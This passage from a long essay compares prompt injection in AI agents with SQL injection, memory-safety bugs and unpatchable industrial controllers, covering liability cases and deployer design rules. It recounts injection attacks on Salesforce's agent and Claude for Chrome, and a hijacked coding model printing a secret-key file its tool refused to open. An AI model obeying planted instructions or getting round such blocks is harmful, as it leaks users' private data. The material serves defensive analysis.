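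Petco, a chain of pet shops, settled similar charges in 2004. It had told shoppers on its website that entering a card number was "completely safe", and a hacker then read card numbers that Petco had stored unencrypted. The FTC alleged that Petco had left out "simple, readily available defenses" that would have blocked the attack. The settlement required a security programme and an independent audit every two years. *Consumer electronics company agrees to settle data security charges* (2009) summarises a later case against the retailer that ran geeks.com, in which the FTC described the missing defences as "free or inexpensive". Hackers had repeatedly attacked the site in the first half of 2007, and the company did not find out until December.

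The companies settled all three cases, so no court tested the FTC's allegations. A claimant in negligence could cite the cases to show that the precaution was cheap and well known. They are weaker authority for a general duty to take that precaution, because the charges against Guess and Petco depended on promises those companies had made.

The UK's Data Protection Act required TalkTalk, a telecoms company, to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to protect personal data, so the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) did not need to rely on a promise by the company when it investigated. In October 2015 an attacker used SQL injection on three web pages that TalkTalk had acquired when it bought Tiscali's UK business in 2009. The attacker accessed the personal details of 156,959 customers, including the bank details of 15,656.

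The ICO's *TalkTalk cyber attack* describes several failures. TalkTalk should have known that the old pages existed, but had neither removed nor secured them. Its database software was outdated and had a bug that let the attacker bypass access restrictions, though a fix had been available for more than three and a half years. Attackers had also used SQL injection against TalkTalk in July and September 2015, and the company did nothing because nobody was monitoring the pages. The ICO noted that the technique had been well understood for over ten years and that known defences existed. According to Inside Privacy's *Inherited Infrastructure, Outdated Software and Other Failings*, the ICO concluded that TalkTalk "ought to have known" an attack would cause substantial damage or distress. The ICO fined the company £400,000, its largest penalty up to then, and TalkTalk paid £320,000 by settling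 early.

Most of TalkTalk's failures would still have been failures if SQL injection had no fix. The company had lost track of what it was running, had not repaired a broken access restriction, and had missed two warnings.

The MOVEit breaches of 2023 involved both the seller of flawed software and a company that bought it. A ransomware gang called Cl0p exploited SQL injection in MOVEit Transfer, a program made by Progress Software that organisations use to send large files, and the attack affected thousands of organisations. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents claimants, quotes an official US alert describing the vulnerability as "previously unknown", but SQL injection had been known for about 25 years.

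In March 2024, CISA and the FBI issued a "Secure by Design" alert, addressed mainly to software manufacturers. The agencies blamed SQL injection on developers' inattention and said the industry had known for decades how to eliminate it. They urged senior executives to order a formal review of their code, and customers to ask whether their suppliers had done one. They also wanted manufacturers to enforce parameterised queries through their programming libraries and through checks on each proposed code change, so that one programmer's mistake could not expose millions of people. The alert is not binding, but a claimant could cite it as a clear statement of what a competent manufacturer does.

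The lawsuits target MOVEit's users as well as its maker. In 2025, a federal judge dismissed many of the claims but let negligence claims continue against Progress and against test groups of organisations that had used the program (Dinzeo, 2025, *Progress, users beat some US claims in MOVEit case*). Several organisations have since agreed to settle. Law360's *In re MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* lists settlements of $5.25 million by Cadence Bank, $2.4 million by a family-owned bank in Nebraska, and $2.5 million by Bank of America and the accounting firm EY. The last covers nearly 200,000 people, which comes to about $12.50 each before legal costs.

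These users resemble the firm with the office assistant more than Guess did. A bank that buys MOVEit cannot rewrite the program's database queries, just as a firm that rents a language model cannot retrain it. A claimant has to show that the bank was careless in some other way, perhaps in how much personal data it left on the server and for how long. A settlement does not establish whether such a claim would have succeeded.

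### Whether the comparison holds

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) draw a direct lesson for AI agents from this history in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, which they summarize as "detection lost and structure won". They argue that programmers solved SQL injection by fixing the structure of the query before the input arrived, rather than by getting better at recognizing malicious queries. The remedy was similar for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people open. Websites now encode what users submit so that browsers display it instead of running it. On this view, a deployer that depends on filters is repeating the mistake of the programmers who relied on escaping, and should enforce limits outside the model instead.

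David C calls the comparison with SQL injection "dangerous". He has noticed that many security professionals with a web application background assume the two flaws are alike, which encourages them to look for an equivalent of the parameterised query. There isn't one, because a language model never separates commands from data. The NCSC had been more open to the comparison two years earlier, when, according to Malwarebytes, it suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future".

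Despite their opposing slogans, the two sides agree on several points. Narisetty and colleagues also say that the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection, and their table of historical fixes lists the one for prompt injection as "open". David C wants fixed safeguards outside the model and distrusts blocklists, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Both would have the firm restrict its assistant's mail tool. They disagree mainly about how much to expect from that restriction, and David C has the stronger argument.

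The parameterised staff directory does everything the vulnerable one did, and no extension number that a visitor types can change the command. By contrast, a mail tool that refuses outside addresses loses a useful function, and a hijacked assistant can still send a confidential file to the wrong colleague or give its user a false summary. In terms of Learned Hand's formula, parameterised queries imposed so little burden and removed so much of the danger that regulators could point out that the fix was free, without estimating the probability or size of the loss. A claimant suing over prompt injection cannot point to a free precaution that removes the flaw, and so has to weigh the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the loss.

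The article that first described SQL injection also gave the fix, so the fix has been public for as long as the flaw. Guess, Petco and TalkTalk were late in applying it, and regulators penalised or corrected the delay. Their cases offer little guidance on what precautions a company should take when no fix exists. They do weaken the excuse that everyone else is doing the same, because by 2010 the FTC had been bringing cases for seven years even though few websites had protected themselves.

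TalkTalk's failures that had nothing to do with the missing fix carry over more easily to AI systems. A deployer can lose track of an assistant connected to the file store two years ago, as TalkTalk lost track of its pages. It can also fail to read its logs. David C recommends watching for failed tool commands, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right. TalkTalk had two such warnings in the three months before its breach.

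The reasoning about security promises also applies to prompt injection. The FTC's charge about encryption required only that Guess's statement was false or misleading, so it did not depend on whether SQL injection had a fix. David C warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. A deployer that copies such a claim into its own privacy policy would be in much the same position as Guess.

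## Memory-safety bugs: decades of partial protection and slow replacement

A programmer can often repair a query that is open to SQL injection in a few minutes. Memory-safety bugs, which are mistakes in how a program uses the computer's memory, also have a known remedy, but it involves rewriting the program in a different language. Nobody can do that quickly for an operating system with tens of millions of lines of code. Software companies have therefore spent decades selling programs they knew would contain such bugs and building protections around them. A firm deploying an AI agent is in a position closer to theirs than to that of Guess or TalkTalk.

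### A name that is too long

Suppose a program in the language C asks visitors for their names:

```
char name[16];
strcpy(name, input);
```

The first line reserves 16 bytes of memory. The second copies in what the visitor typed, up to the marker at the end of the text, without checking whether it fits. If the visitor sends 40 bytes, the last 24 overwrite whatever the program keeps next to the name.

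The nearby memory usually includes a return address, which is where the processor continues when it finishes the current part of the program. An attacker can include machine instructions in the "name" and choose the excess bytes so that the return address points to them. The processor then runs the attacker's instructions with all the program's privileges. This attack is called a buffer overflow. The Morris worm used one to spread across the early internet in 1988, by sending 536 bytes to a program that had reserved 512.

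The attack works because most computers keep data and code in the same memory, as CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023) explains. Language models have a similar weakness.

C and C++ leave length checks to the programmer. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Python and Rust do them automatically, so a program that tries to access item 11 in a list of 10 stops with an error instead of accessing whatever comes next in memory. They also keep a program from using memory it has already freed, another common mistake. Most rely on a garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory while the program runs and can cause unpredictable delays. Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, enforces most of its rules before the program runs and needs no garbage collector, so it is a practical replacement for C in operating systems.

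### What each protection leaves open

Non-executable memory marks the area that holds the visitor's name as data, so the processor does not run instructions from it. Attackers responded with return-oriented programming, which uses the overflow to string together fragments of code already in the program. The protection enforced a separation between data and code that language models lack, but attackers could still take over the program.

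Address randomisation makes those fragments harder to find by loading the program's parts at different addresses each time it runs. Without it, an attack that works on one copy of a program works on every copy. But attackers can often make a program reveal one address, which helps them work out others.

Control-flow integrity checks each jump whose destination the program calculates as it runs, and shuts the program down if the destination is not permitted. According to CISA, researchers have found many ways around these checks, and attackers have used some of them. The checks also don't stop an attacker who leaves the jumps alone and overwrites data, such as the record of whether a user is an administrator.

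With memory tagging, the processor gives each block of memory a tag and raises an error if a later access carries a different tag. The chip designer Arm estimates the overhead at 1–2%. Arm's version has 16 possible tags, so if the system assigns them at random, about one stray access in 16 will match by chance. Memory tagging also requires a processor that supports it.

Sandboxing runs part of a program with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over that part needs a second bug to get out. Researchers often find such bugs, and every extra sandbox makes the software more complex and uses resources that a phone may not have. Sandboxing is a form of containment. The other four protections are more like model hardening, because they make a takeover less likely without ruling it out.

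### Chrome's Rule of 2

Google's Chrome browser has to process pages, images and fonts from anyone on the internet, and much of its code is in C++. Since 2019 its security team has applied a rule that code may combine no more than two of the following: untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privilege. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, sets out this rule in *The Rule Of 2*.

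For example, suppose a developer wants Chrome's main process, which can do anything the user can do, to open a PNG image from a website. Using an image decoder written in C there would break the rule. The developer could use a decoder written in Rust, or have a sandboxed process decode the image and pass on a plain grid of pixels, which is simple enough for the main process to read safely. The rule also allows the C decoder in the main process if Chrome can verify cryptographically that the image came from a trusted company.

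The security team generally refuses to approve new features that break the rule. This makes the rule stricter than most security advice, and the team admits that it already stops developers from shipping some features. But older code still breaks it. On Windows, the process that handles network traffic is written in C++, receives data from any website and has no sandbox by default. Chromium places the network service in "the doom zone". Giving each website its own network process would limit the damage if an attacker took one over, but it would greatly increase the number of processes. The team prioritizes preventing new violations while it works through the existing ones. For instance, it has replaced a C++ parser for JSON, a common data format, with one written in Rust.

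Willison, in *Chromium Docs*, notes that the rule resembles his own warning about AI agents, and Meta has a version for agents called the Agents Rule of Two. A firm with an office assistant has fewer choices than a Chrome developer, because it cannot replace the language model with one immune to prompt injection. Under the Rule of 2, it would have to keep strangers' emails away from the assistant or give the assistant little privilege.

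### What the counts show

For years, the usual estimate was that memory-safety bugs made up about 70% of vulnerabilities. Microsoft's figure covered the vulnerabilities it catalogued from 2006 to 2018, and Chromium reported a similar share. These figures are weak evidence of how well the protections worked, because most protections make bugs harder to exploit without removing them. Google's Project Zero team provided more direct evidence that attackers were still exploiting these bugs despite the protections. It found that 67% of zero-day vulnerabilities in 2021, meaning those that attackers used before a fix was available, were memory-safety bugs.

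Google's Android team began using memory-safe languages for new code in 2019, after concluding that coping with memory-safety bugs would cost more in the long run than preventing them (CISA, *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities*, 2025). These bugs made up 76% of Android's new vulnerabilities that year (Privacy Guides, *Google*, 2025). In 2025 their share was below 20% for the first time (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). That figure covers both Google's own code and outside code in Android, and Vander Stoep considered it close to final when he published it in November. The number of memory-safety bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the drop in share was not only due to other bugs becoming more common.

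Google did this without rewriting most of Android. Old code tends to have fewer vulnerabilities than new code, so a company gets most of the benefit by using a memory-safe language for new code.

Vander Stoep puts the historical density of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's C and C++ code at about 1,000 per million lines. Google has found one such vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. A ratio based on one bug is unreliable, and people have had less time to find bugs in the newer code. But even if Google found nine more, the density would be 2 per million lines, about 500 times lower than in C and C++.

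That one bug was an overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder, and Google fixed it before release. Such overflows remain possible because Rust lets programmers bypass some of its checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. An older, partial protection would still have kept attackers from exploiting this one, because Android's memory allocator places forbidden zones around large blocks of memory.

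Rust also seems to have saved Google time. Changes in Rust spend about 25% less time in code review than changes in C++, and Google has to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of engineers but did not assign work to each language at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work. Even so, the burden of using a safe language (the B in Learned Hand's formula) now looks small for new code once a team has learned the language, though it remains large for old code.

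### Cheaper proofs and cheaper attacks

Old code may be getting easier to secure too. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input in a defined range, whereas testing tries only some of those inputs. It used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program varied and often invalid data to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted these tests into formal statements,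 and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. The project also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, and prepared fixes for them.

Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. No human could read them all, but a proof checker called Rocq can confirm each step, so users do not have to trust Claude's reasoning, though they still have to trust the description of what it proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees apply to 239 specific entry points in the libraries and to a model of Linux on RISC-V processors. Most servers have x86 processors, which are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing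 Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what he believes is the first published end-to-end proof for an ordinary Linux program on x86. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but warns that verified systems can still have bugs. For example, a program with no memory errors may still send a file to the wrong person.

No comparable proof exists that a language model will ignore a hostile email. But a mail tool that blocks outside addresses is ordinary software, and a buyer may soon be able to ask for a proof that it works.

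AI is also making bugs easier to find. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. Attackers can also use models to find bugs. If attacks are becoming more likely while the cost of removing bugs falls, a company's decision to leave old code as it is will be harder to defend under Hand's formula.

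### What governments asked of vendors

The 2023 guidance from CISA and agencies in five countries urged software makers to publish "memory safe roadmaps" with dated phases, including a date after which they would write new code only in memory-safe languages. A senior executive was to sign each roadmap. The agencies accepted that the change would take years and recommended the older protections for code that companies could not yet replace.

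CISA then took a harsher tone. Its *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), written with the FBI, calls it "dangerous" to develop a new product line for critical infrastructure in a memory-unsafe language when a safe one is readily available. It also calls it "dangerous" for an existing product to have no published memory-safety roadmap, and asks manufacturers to publish one by the end of 2025 and make a "reasonable effort" to follow it. Products whose support will end before 2030 are exempt. A month later, CISA and the FBI called buffer overflows "unforgivable defects".

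The bad-practices guide is explicitly non-binding, but *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* (Livesay, 2025) reports that some in the industry saw it as a possible starting point for a software liability law. The guide's phrases "readily available" and "reasonable effort" would fit easily into a negligence claim.

The campaign lost its leaders soon afterwards. MeriTalk reports that Jack Cable left CISA in January 2025, and that Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their departures in April and later joined a private institute. CISA's acting director told CyberScoop that the agency's approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles. That June, CISA and the National Security Agency published another guide to memory-safe languages. The deadline for roadmaps passed at the end of the year, and the guidance set no penalty for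 missing it. In November 2026 Lord and Zabierek, who had helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign a voluntary security pledge, launched their own software safety organisation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

No court or regulator appears to have held a company negligent simply for using C or C++, but regulators have punished related failures. In 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Gloucester City Council £100,000 for not installing an available fix for Heartbleed, a memory-safety bug in a popular encryption library. An attacker had used the bug to download more than 30,000 of the council's emails. In 2013 the phone maker HTC settled FTC charges that it had ignored well-known secure coding practices and failed to test its software properly. The FTC did not object to HTC's choice of programming language.

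Software licences usually disclaim liability, and most of the losses are purely economic, so customers have had little chance of winning in court. A claimant would also have had to show that a reasonable company would have abandoned C when almost no operating-system maker had done so. *The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to find a whole industry's practice negligent, but the precaution in that case was a cheap radio, and rewriting an operating system costs far more.

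### Tolerable progress or a failure of incentives

A vendor could fairly describe this history as tolerable progress. Before Rust, companies had few practical alternatives to C for operating systems and other software that needed speed and close control of the hardware. They added the protections they could and replaced code as better tools appeared. Strict liability in the 1990s might have driven useful products off the market and driven away the volunteers who wrote free software in C.

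A less forgiving explanation is that vendors moved slowly because most of the harm fell on other people. Customers installed the repeated updates and suffered the breaches, while a vendor that spent heavily on safer code had no easy way to show buyers the difference. CISA's acting director described this as "passing the cost of poorly designed products on to consumers". Android's record supports the criticism, because Google cut Android's memory-safety bugs by more than three-quarters in five years and found the new code easier to maintain. Google did this without a court order, but few companies have its engineers or suffer as much from their own bugs.

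The first reading seems right for most of the period before 2015, and for much old code even now. It is much less convincing for a company that starts a new product in C++ today when Rust would do. By 2025, US guidance asked companies to reduce the danger from existing unsafe code in the short term, for example with compiler or hardware controls, and to publish a roadmap for eliminating memory-safety bugs in the long term. A deployer of AI agents can also reduce the danger now, but it cannot set a date for removing prompt injection because there is no safe model to move to. It therefore cannot make the kind of promise that made long reliance on partial protection easier to excuse.

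## Unpatched industrial systems: running equipment that cannot be fixed

Owners of factories, power stations and waterworks often cannot set such a date either. Programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that read the plant's sensors, control their pumps, valves and motors. Many of these controllers have well-known flaws that nobody will ever repair. Owners usually leave the controller alone and restrict what can reach it, which makes industrial security the closest precedent for containing an AI agent.

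### Why the flaws stay

An industrial controller may run for twenty years, compared with about five for an office computer. In that time, its manufacturer may stop issuing patches or go out of business. Installing a patch usually requires a restart, which is hard to schedule in a plant that runs day and night. SiliconANGLE quotes John Gallagher of Viakoo, a company that sells security for such equipment, as calling the pace of repair "glacial". Operators have to negotiate a maintenance window, and a machine that fails to restart can be very expensive. According to 2023 figures in Microsoft's *Critical Cybersecurity Challenges*, 78% of devices on industrial networks had known vulnerabilities, and 46% had vulnerabilities that no patch could fix.

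Other weaknesses come from the protocols that controllers use. Modbus, which dates from 1979 and is still common, sends commands like this one:

```
11 06 00 01 00 03
```

The first byte addresses unit 17 (11 in hexadecimal). The second is the command to write a value, and the rest give the register's address and the new value, 3. The message has no field for the sender's identity or a password. That was tolerable when an attacker had to get into the plant and plug in a cable. Once owners connected their plants to office networks and the internet, any computer that could reach the controller could command it.

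### Flaws that are design features

In January 2012 Digital Bond, a small industrial security firm, presented Project Basecamp, in which volunteers attacked controllers from General Electric, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and others. Some attacks needed no programming error. One stopped a Rockwell controller with its own stop command, and another replaced the control program in a Schneider device through the function engineers use to do so. Digital Bond put several attacks into a free hacking toolkit to press manufacturers to act. It also coined the phrase "insecure by design", as Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* recounts.

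The security company Forescout looked again ten years later and published 56 flaws in June 2022. They included insecure engineering protocols, broken login checks, insecure firmware updates and built-in functions that let an attacker run code, according to CISA (2022). More than a third let an attacker compromise login credentials. Industrial Cyber's *Vedere Labs identifies OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities caused by insecure-by-design practices across OT environments* quotes Forescout's prediction that many of the flaws would stay unpatched for a long time because they affect the equipment's core functions.

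Forescout now counts 61 flaws in more than 100 models from 13 manufacturers. Many of the products had security certificates or were sold as "secure by design". A buyer who asked only for the certificate would have learned little about whether the device checks who sends it commands.

### Protecting a controller from outside

Under IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, the owner divides a plant into zones, groups of equipment with similar security needs. The owner then identifies every channel of communication between zones, called a conduit, and controls what may pass through it. Each zone gets a target security level, from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with ample resources). If an old controller cannot check passwords, the owner can compensate by placing a device in front of it that does.

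The US standards agency NIST calls such a substitute a compensating control in SP 800-82, its guide to securing industrial systems. The substitute should give protection equivalent or comparable to that of the control it replaces.

One of the strongest substitutes for patching is a one-way data link. It has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other, so no signal can travel back, no matter what software an attacker controls. Plants use these links to send readings out to the people who need them.

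Owners also limit the physical damage that a hijacked controller can do. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the controller commands. Many plants add a safety system, a separate computer that shuts the process down in an emergency, but it can have flaws too. In 2017 attackers used the TRITON malware to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Someone had left a key switch on the controllers in the position that allows programming. The attack accidentally triggered a shutdown, which is how the plant's staff discovered it.

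### One water works, before and after

Suppose a small waterworks has its office computers, operators' screens and twelve controllers on one network. One controller runs a pump that adds sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, to make the water less acidic. An accounts clerk opens an infected attachment, which gives an intruder access to the clerk's computer. From there, the intruder can scan the network, find the controller and send it a Modbus message that turns the pump up to full. The intruder doesn't need a password or a bug in the controller to do this.

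The owner then splits the network into an office zone and a control zone, joined by a one-way link that carries readings from the control zone to a database the office can search. An intruder on the clerk's computer can still steal billing records and look up yesterday's chemical doses, but cannot reach any controller.

The controller is as vulnerable as before, and an engineer's infected laptop could still reach it from inside the control zone. So the owner also fits a smaller pump that cannot deliver a dangerous dose, and an independent sensor wired to cut the pump's power. These precautions mean that engineers can no longer fix a fault from home at night, and the smaller pump may not have enough capacity if the works expands.

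### A legal rule for leaving a patch off

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the electricity grid. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, which makes them binding. One of them, CIP-007, gives a utility a lawful way to run equipment without installing an available patch.

CIP-007-6, the version now in force, requires a utility to assess newly released security patches at least once every 35 days to see which apply to its systems. Within 35 days of completing the assessment, the utility must install each applicable patch, write a dated mitigation plan or revise an existing one, according to Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* (2026), a regional regulator's training material. The next version, NERC's *CIP-007-7*, keeps both deadlines. Under it, the plan must state what the utility will do,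 and by when, to reduce the danger from the flaws each patch would have fixed. The utility must carry out the plan on time unless a designated senior manager or a delegate approves a revision or an extension.

The rule sets no maximum length for a plan, so a utility could leave a patch uninstalled for years if it blocked the vulnerable service at a firewall and kept the records to prove it. But ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2023), guidance from another regional regulator, notes that the rule covers only vulnerabilities that a utility learns of through the release of a patch, so a flaw with no patch never triggers its deadlines. A similar rule for AI deployers, if anyone adopted one, would need a different trigger, because nobody is going to release a patch for prompt injection.

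The grid standards have separate rules for equipment that cannot meet a requirement, such as satellite clocks and door-control panels that lack a required function. Since 2008 utilities have been able to apply for an exception by justifying it, describing substitute protections and planning to phase out the exception. They complained that the process was slow and that they had to apply again whenever they added another device of the same kind. NERC proposed letting utilities decide for themselves when a system could not meet a requirement, with auditors checking the decision later.

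In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), an order issued in March, FERC accepted that utilities could use exceptions without advance approval, but it refused to rely on audits alone. It noted that the standards did not expressly require a utility to put any substitute protection in place. It therefore ordered NERC to write clear criteria for using the exceptions and to make utilities report each one, with the reason for it and the substitute protection. NERC must send FERC an annual analysis as well. The order also approved the new version of CIP-007, which becomes mandatory in 2028, though utilities can adopt it earlier.

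The maximum penalty under the Federal Power Act is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Actual penalties are usually far lower. Crowell & Moring's *Delayed Self-Report and Poor Internal Controls Lead to Greater Penalties* (2019) describes a proposed penalty of $356,000 for a utility that had not patched the system controlling physical access to several substations. A wrong setting hid the patches for a year, and automatic installation then failed. The utility chose not to install them by hand because the system was at the end of its life, might not survive a restart and had no backup.

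That fear may well have been reasonable. The current patch rule would have let the utility leave the patches off if it had written and carried out a plan to reduce the danger by other means. NERC charged it under an older standard on physical security. The utility also waited 210 days to report the violation, so it received no credit for self-reporting.

Other cases suggest that regulators look at a utility's whole record. In White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*, one utility left the timeframes out of its mitigation plan, among other lapses, but paid no penalty, partly because its other controls made harm unlikely. Another assessed three patches two days late and paid $220,000, apparently in a settlement that also covered other violations, and the regulator counted its compliance history against it. NERC (2019) approved a $1 million penalty for many failures, including not documenting the compensating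 measures for devices that could not raise an alert after repeated failed logins. The same year, a group of companies faced a $10 million penalty, and SecurityWeek reports that their serious violations included not installing available patches "for months and even years".

An article on Energy Central criticises the patch rule for ignoring how much risk each flaw poses. Utilities have to spend time on patches that make little difference when they could be dealing with more dangerous flaws that the rule doesn't cover. Compliance is not improving either. The *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) from WECC, the regulator for the western grid, reports that self-reported security violations have risen 50% in four years, with a notable increase in patching violations. Some of that rise may come from utilities getting better at finding their mistakes. CIP-007 also exempts operators that have only "low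 impact" systems, so many small sites do not have to follow it.

### Where containment failed

The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, although their network had no internet connection. It could spread on memory sticks and in the project files that engineers use to program controllers, which even an isolated plant needs some way to update. Contractors probably carried it in. Stuxnet then altered the programs in Siemens controllers so that centrifuges ran at damaging speeds while the operators saw recordings of normal readings.

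In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards attacked controllers made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. The controllers were on the open internet with no such isolation, and many still had the default password, 1111, or none. At a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the hackers put an anti-Israel message on the screen, and staff switched to manual operation. A similar attack in the west of Ireland cut off the water to about 180 households for two days. US agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices, 34 of them in American water and wastewater facilities. The owners could have prevented this by changing the password and disconnecting the controllers from the internet, which would have cost about as little as the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*.

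Some industrial control systems are still exposed to the internet. In April 2025 intruders used an internet-accessible control panel with a weak password to open a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, for about four hours. Nobody was hurt, and the Norwegian authorities later blamed pro-Russian hackers. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for attacks carried out with AI.

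Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a similar warning at a New York Times conference on 18 November 2026. "There is a lot of stuff in our critical infrastructure that's unpatchable," he said (quoted in Technopolis News, *Satya Nadella says much of US critical infrastructure is unpatchable*, 2026). His examples were internet-connected firmware, chillers, and heating and ventilation systems. Nadella gave no count, and Microsoft sells security products, but his general point is hard to dispute. AI tools find flaws faster, so companies have less time to test a patch before attackers use the flaw. Udinmwen also describes this problem in *Microsoft CEO warns AI tools are forcing companies to deploy emergency patches* (2026). At a plant, an untested patch may itself cause the stoppage the owner fears.

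These incidents cannot show how often containment works, because an attack that a firewall stops seldom makes the news. They do suggest that, after a breach, an investigator should look for a connection that the owner forgot, or one that maintenance staff needed and nobody secured.

### How far the comparison goes

Containment suits industrial equipment because its traffic is narrow and predictable. A firewall at the water works can let one computer write to one register, accept only values from 0 to 10 and reject everything else. Those rules might stay the same for years. The firm with the office assistant cannot write similar rules for incoming email, because it bought the assistant to deal with messages nobody could predict. It can limit which tools the assistant may use and which addresses it may write to, but a permitted action, such as an email to a colleague, can still do harm.

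The water works can use a link that only carries data out, because its controllers need nothing from the office. An email assistant has to read text from strangers, which can carry an attack, so the firm would have to protect its files by restricting what the assistant can send out.

An owner of old industrial equipment also has a better excuse for keeping it. Many owners bought their controllers before anyone expected to connect them to the internet, and a town cannot go without water while the waterworks replaces them. A firm that installs an assistant in 2026 knows about prompt injection when it decides what to connect, and it can switch the assistant off for a day, though staff would lose some time.

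Some agents do have jobs almost as narrow as a controller's. An agent that matches invoices to purchase orders needs to read two kinds of document and write one kind of record, so its deployer could restrict it nearly as tightly as the chemical pump. The deployer would find it hard to justify also letting the agent search the whole file store and send email.

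## Deciding what the system may read and do

An agent that only matches invoices is easy to restrict because its job is narrow. For most other agents, the deployer has to work out the limits, ideally before launch, when nobody depends on the agent's access yet. This takes no expertise in machine learning. The deployer lists what the agent reads and can do, assumes an attacker has taken it over, and changes the design until the worst result is tolerable.

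### From two lists to a decision

A careful deployer first asks whether the job needs an agent. In the May 2026 post that New Business reprinted, the NCSC suggests considering whether to simplify the process, drop it or automate it in a less risky way. If staff copy order numbers out of emails, for example, a web form might collect them without a language model.

If the job does need an agent, the deployer lists every input and everyone who can write to it. Who can write the text matters much more than where it is stored. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, by Willison, describes an attack on Salesforce's agent that researchers at Noma Security revealed in September 2025. The hostile text entered through a public web form that feeds sales enquiries into a company's customer database, and it stayed there until an employee asked the agent about that enquiry. Strangers can write to part of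 a customer database, even though most employees would call it an internal source. They can also write calendar invitations and the supplier documents that staff save in the file store.

Other software can supply input too. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes research showing that any extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar by forging a click. Claude for Chrome did not check whether a person had made the click.

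The deployer then lists every tool, data store and credential. Credentials need their own entries because they often reach further than the tools that use them. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC counts access keys, signed-in sessions and OAuth grants (standing permissions for one program to act in another on a user's behalf) as part of an agent's "blast radius". The list should also record everything each tool can do, whatever its intended purpose. Google's coding tool Antigravity refused by default to open certain files, including one that held secret keys. In a demonstration that Willison reported in November 2025, the hijacked model printed that file with an ordinary system command.

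Once both lists are complete, the deployer assumes the system has been hijacked and asks, as David C suggests, what the worst outcome would be if a hostile stranger had direct access to the tools. The answer should be concrete, such as "emails the payroll file to himself", because a rating like "data loss: high" doesn't help anyone make a decision. Assuming the hijacking also means the deployer need not guess how likely it is. A court would still weigh that likelihood, but the deployer can estimate the harm far better.

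If the worst result is intolerable, the deployer can remove a power the job does not need, split the system so that the part reading strangers' text does not hold the dangerous powers, or decline to deploy. After each change, the deployer has to work out the worst result again, because removing one route to harm often leaves another.

### The lethal trifecta

Checking every combination of inputs and powers is slow, so engineers have proposed shortcuts. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: exposure to untrusted content, which can carry the attacker's instructions; access to private data; and a way to communicate externally, which can send the data out. If the agent lacks any one of these, the theft fails even if the attacker fully controls the model.

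Willison thinks a system's ability to send data out is generally the easiest capability to remove. An email assistant has to read strangers' messages and private mail to be useful, but it can do a lot without sending anything.

The test covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledges. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and can delete files, but has no way to send anything out, would pass the test even though a malicious email could make it delete a project folder.

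### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the owner of Facebook published that October and named after Chrome's rule, covers more kinds of harm. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, for instance by deleting a file or placing an order. An agent may have at most two of the three properties within a session, meaning one run of the model with the same accumulated text. If the job needs all three, the agent must not work autonomously and needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

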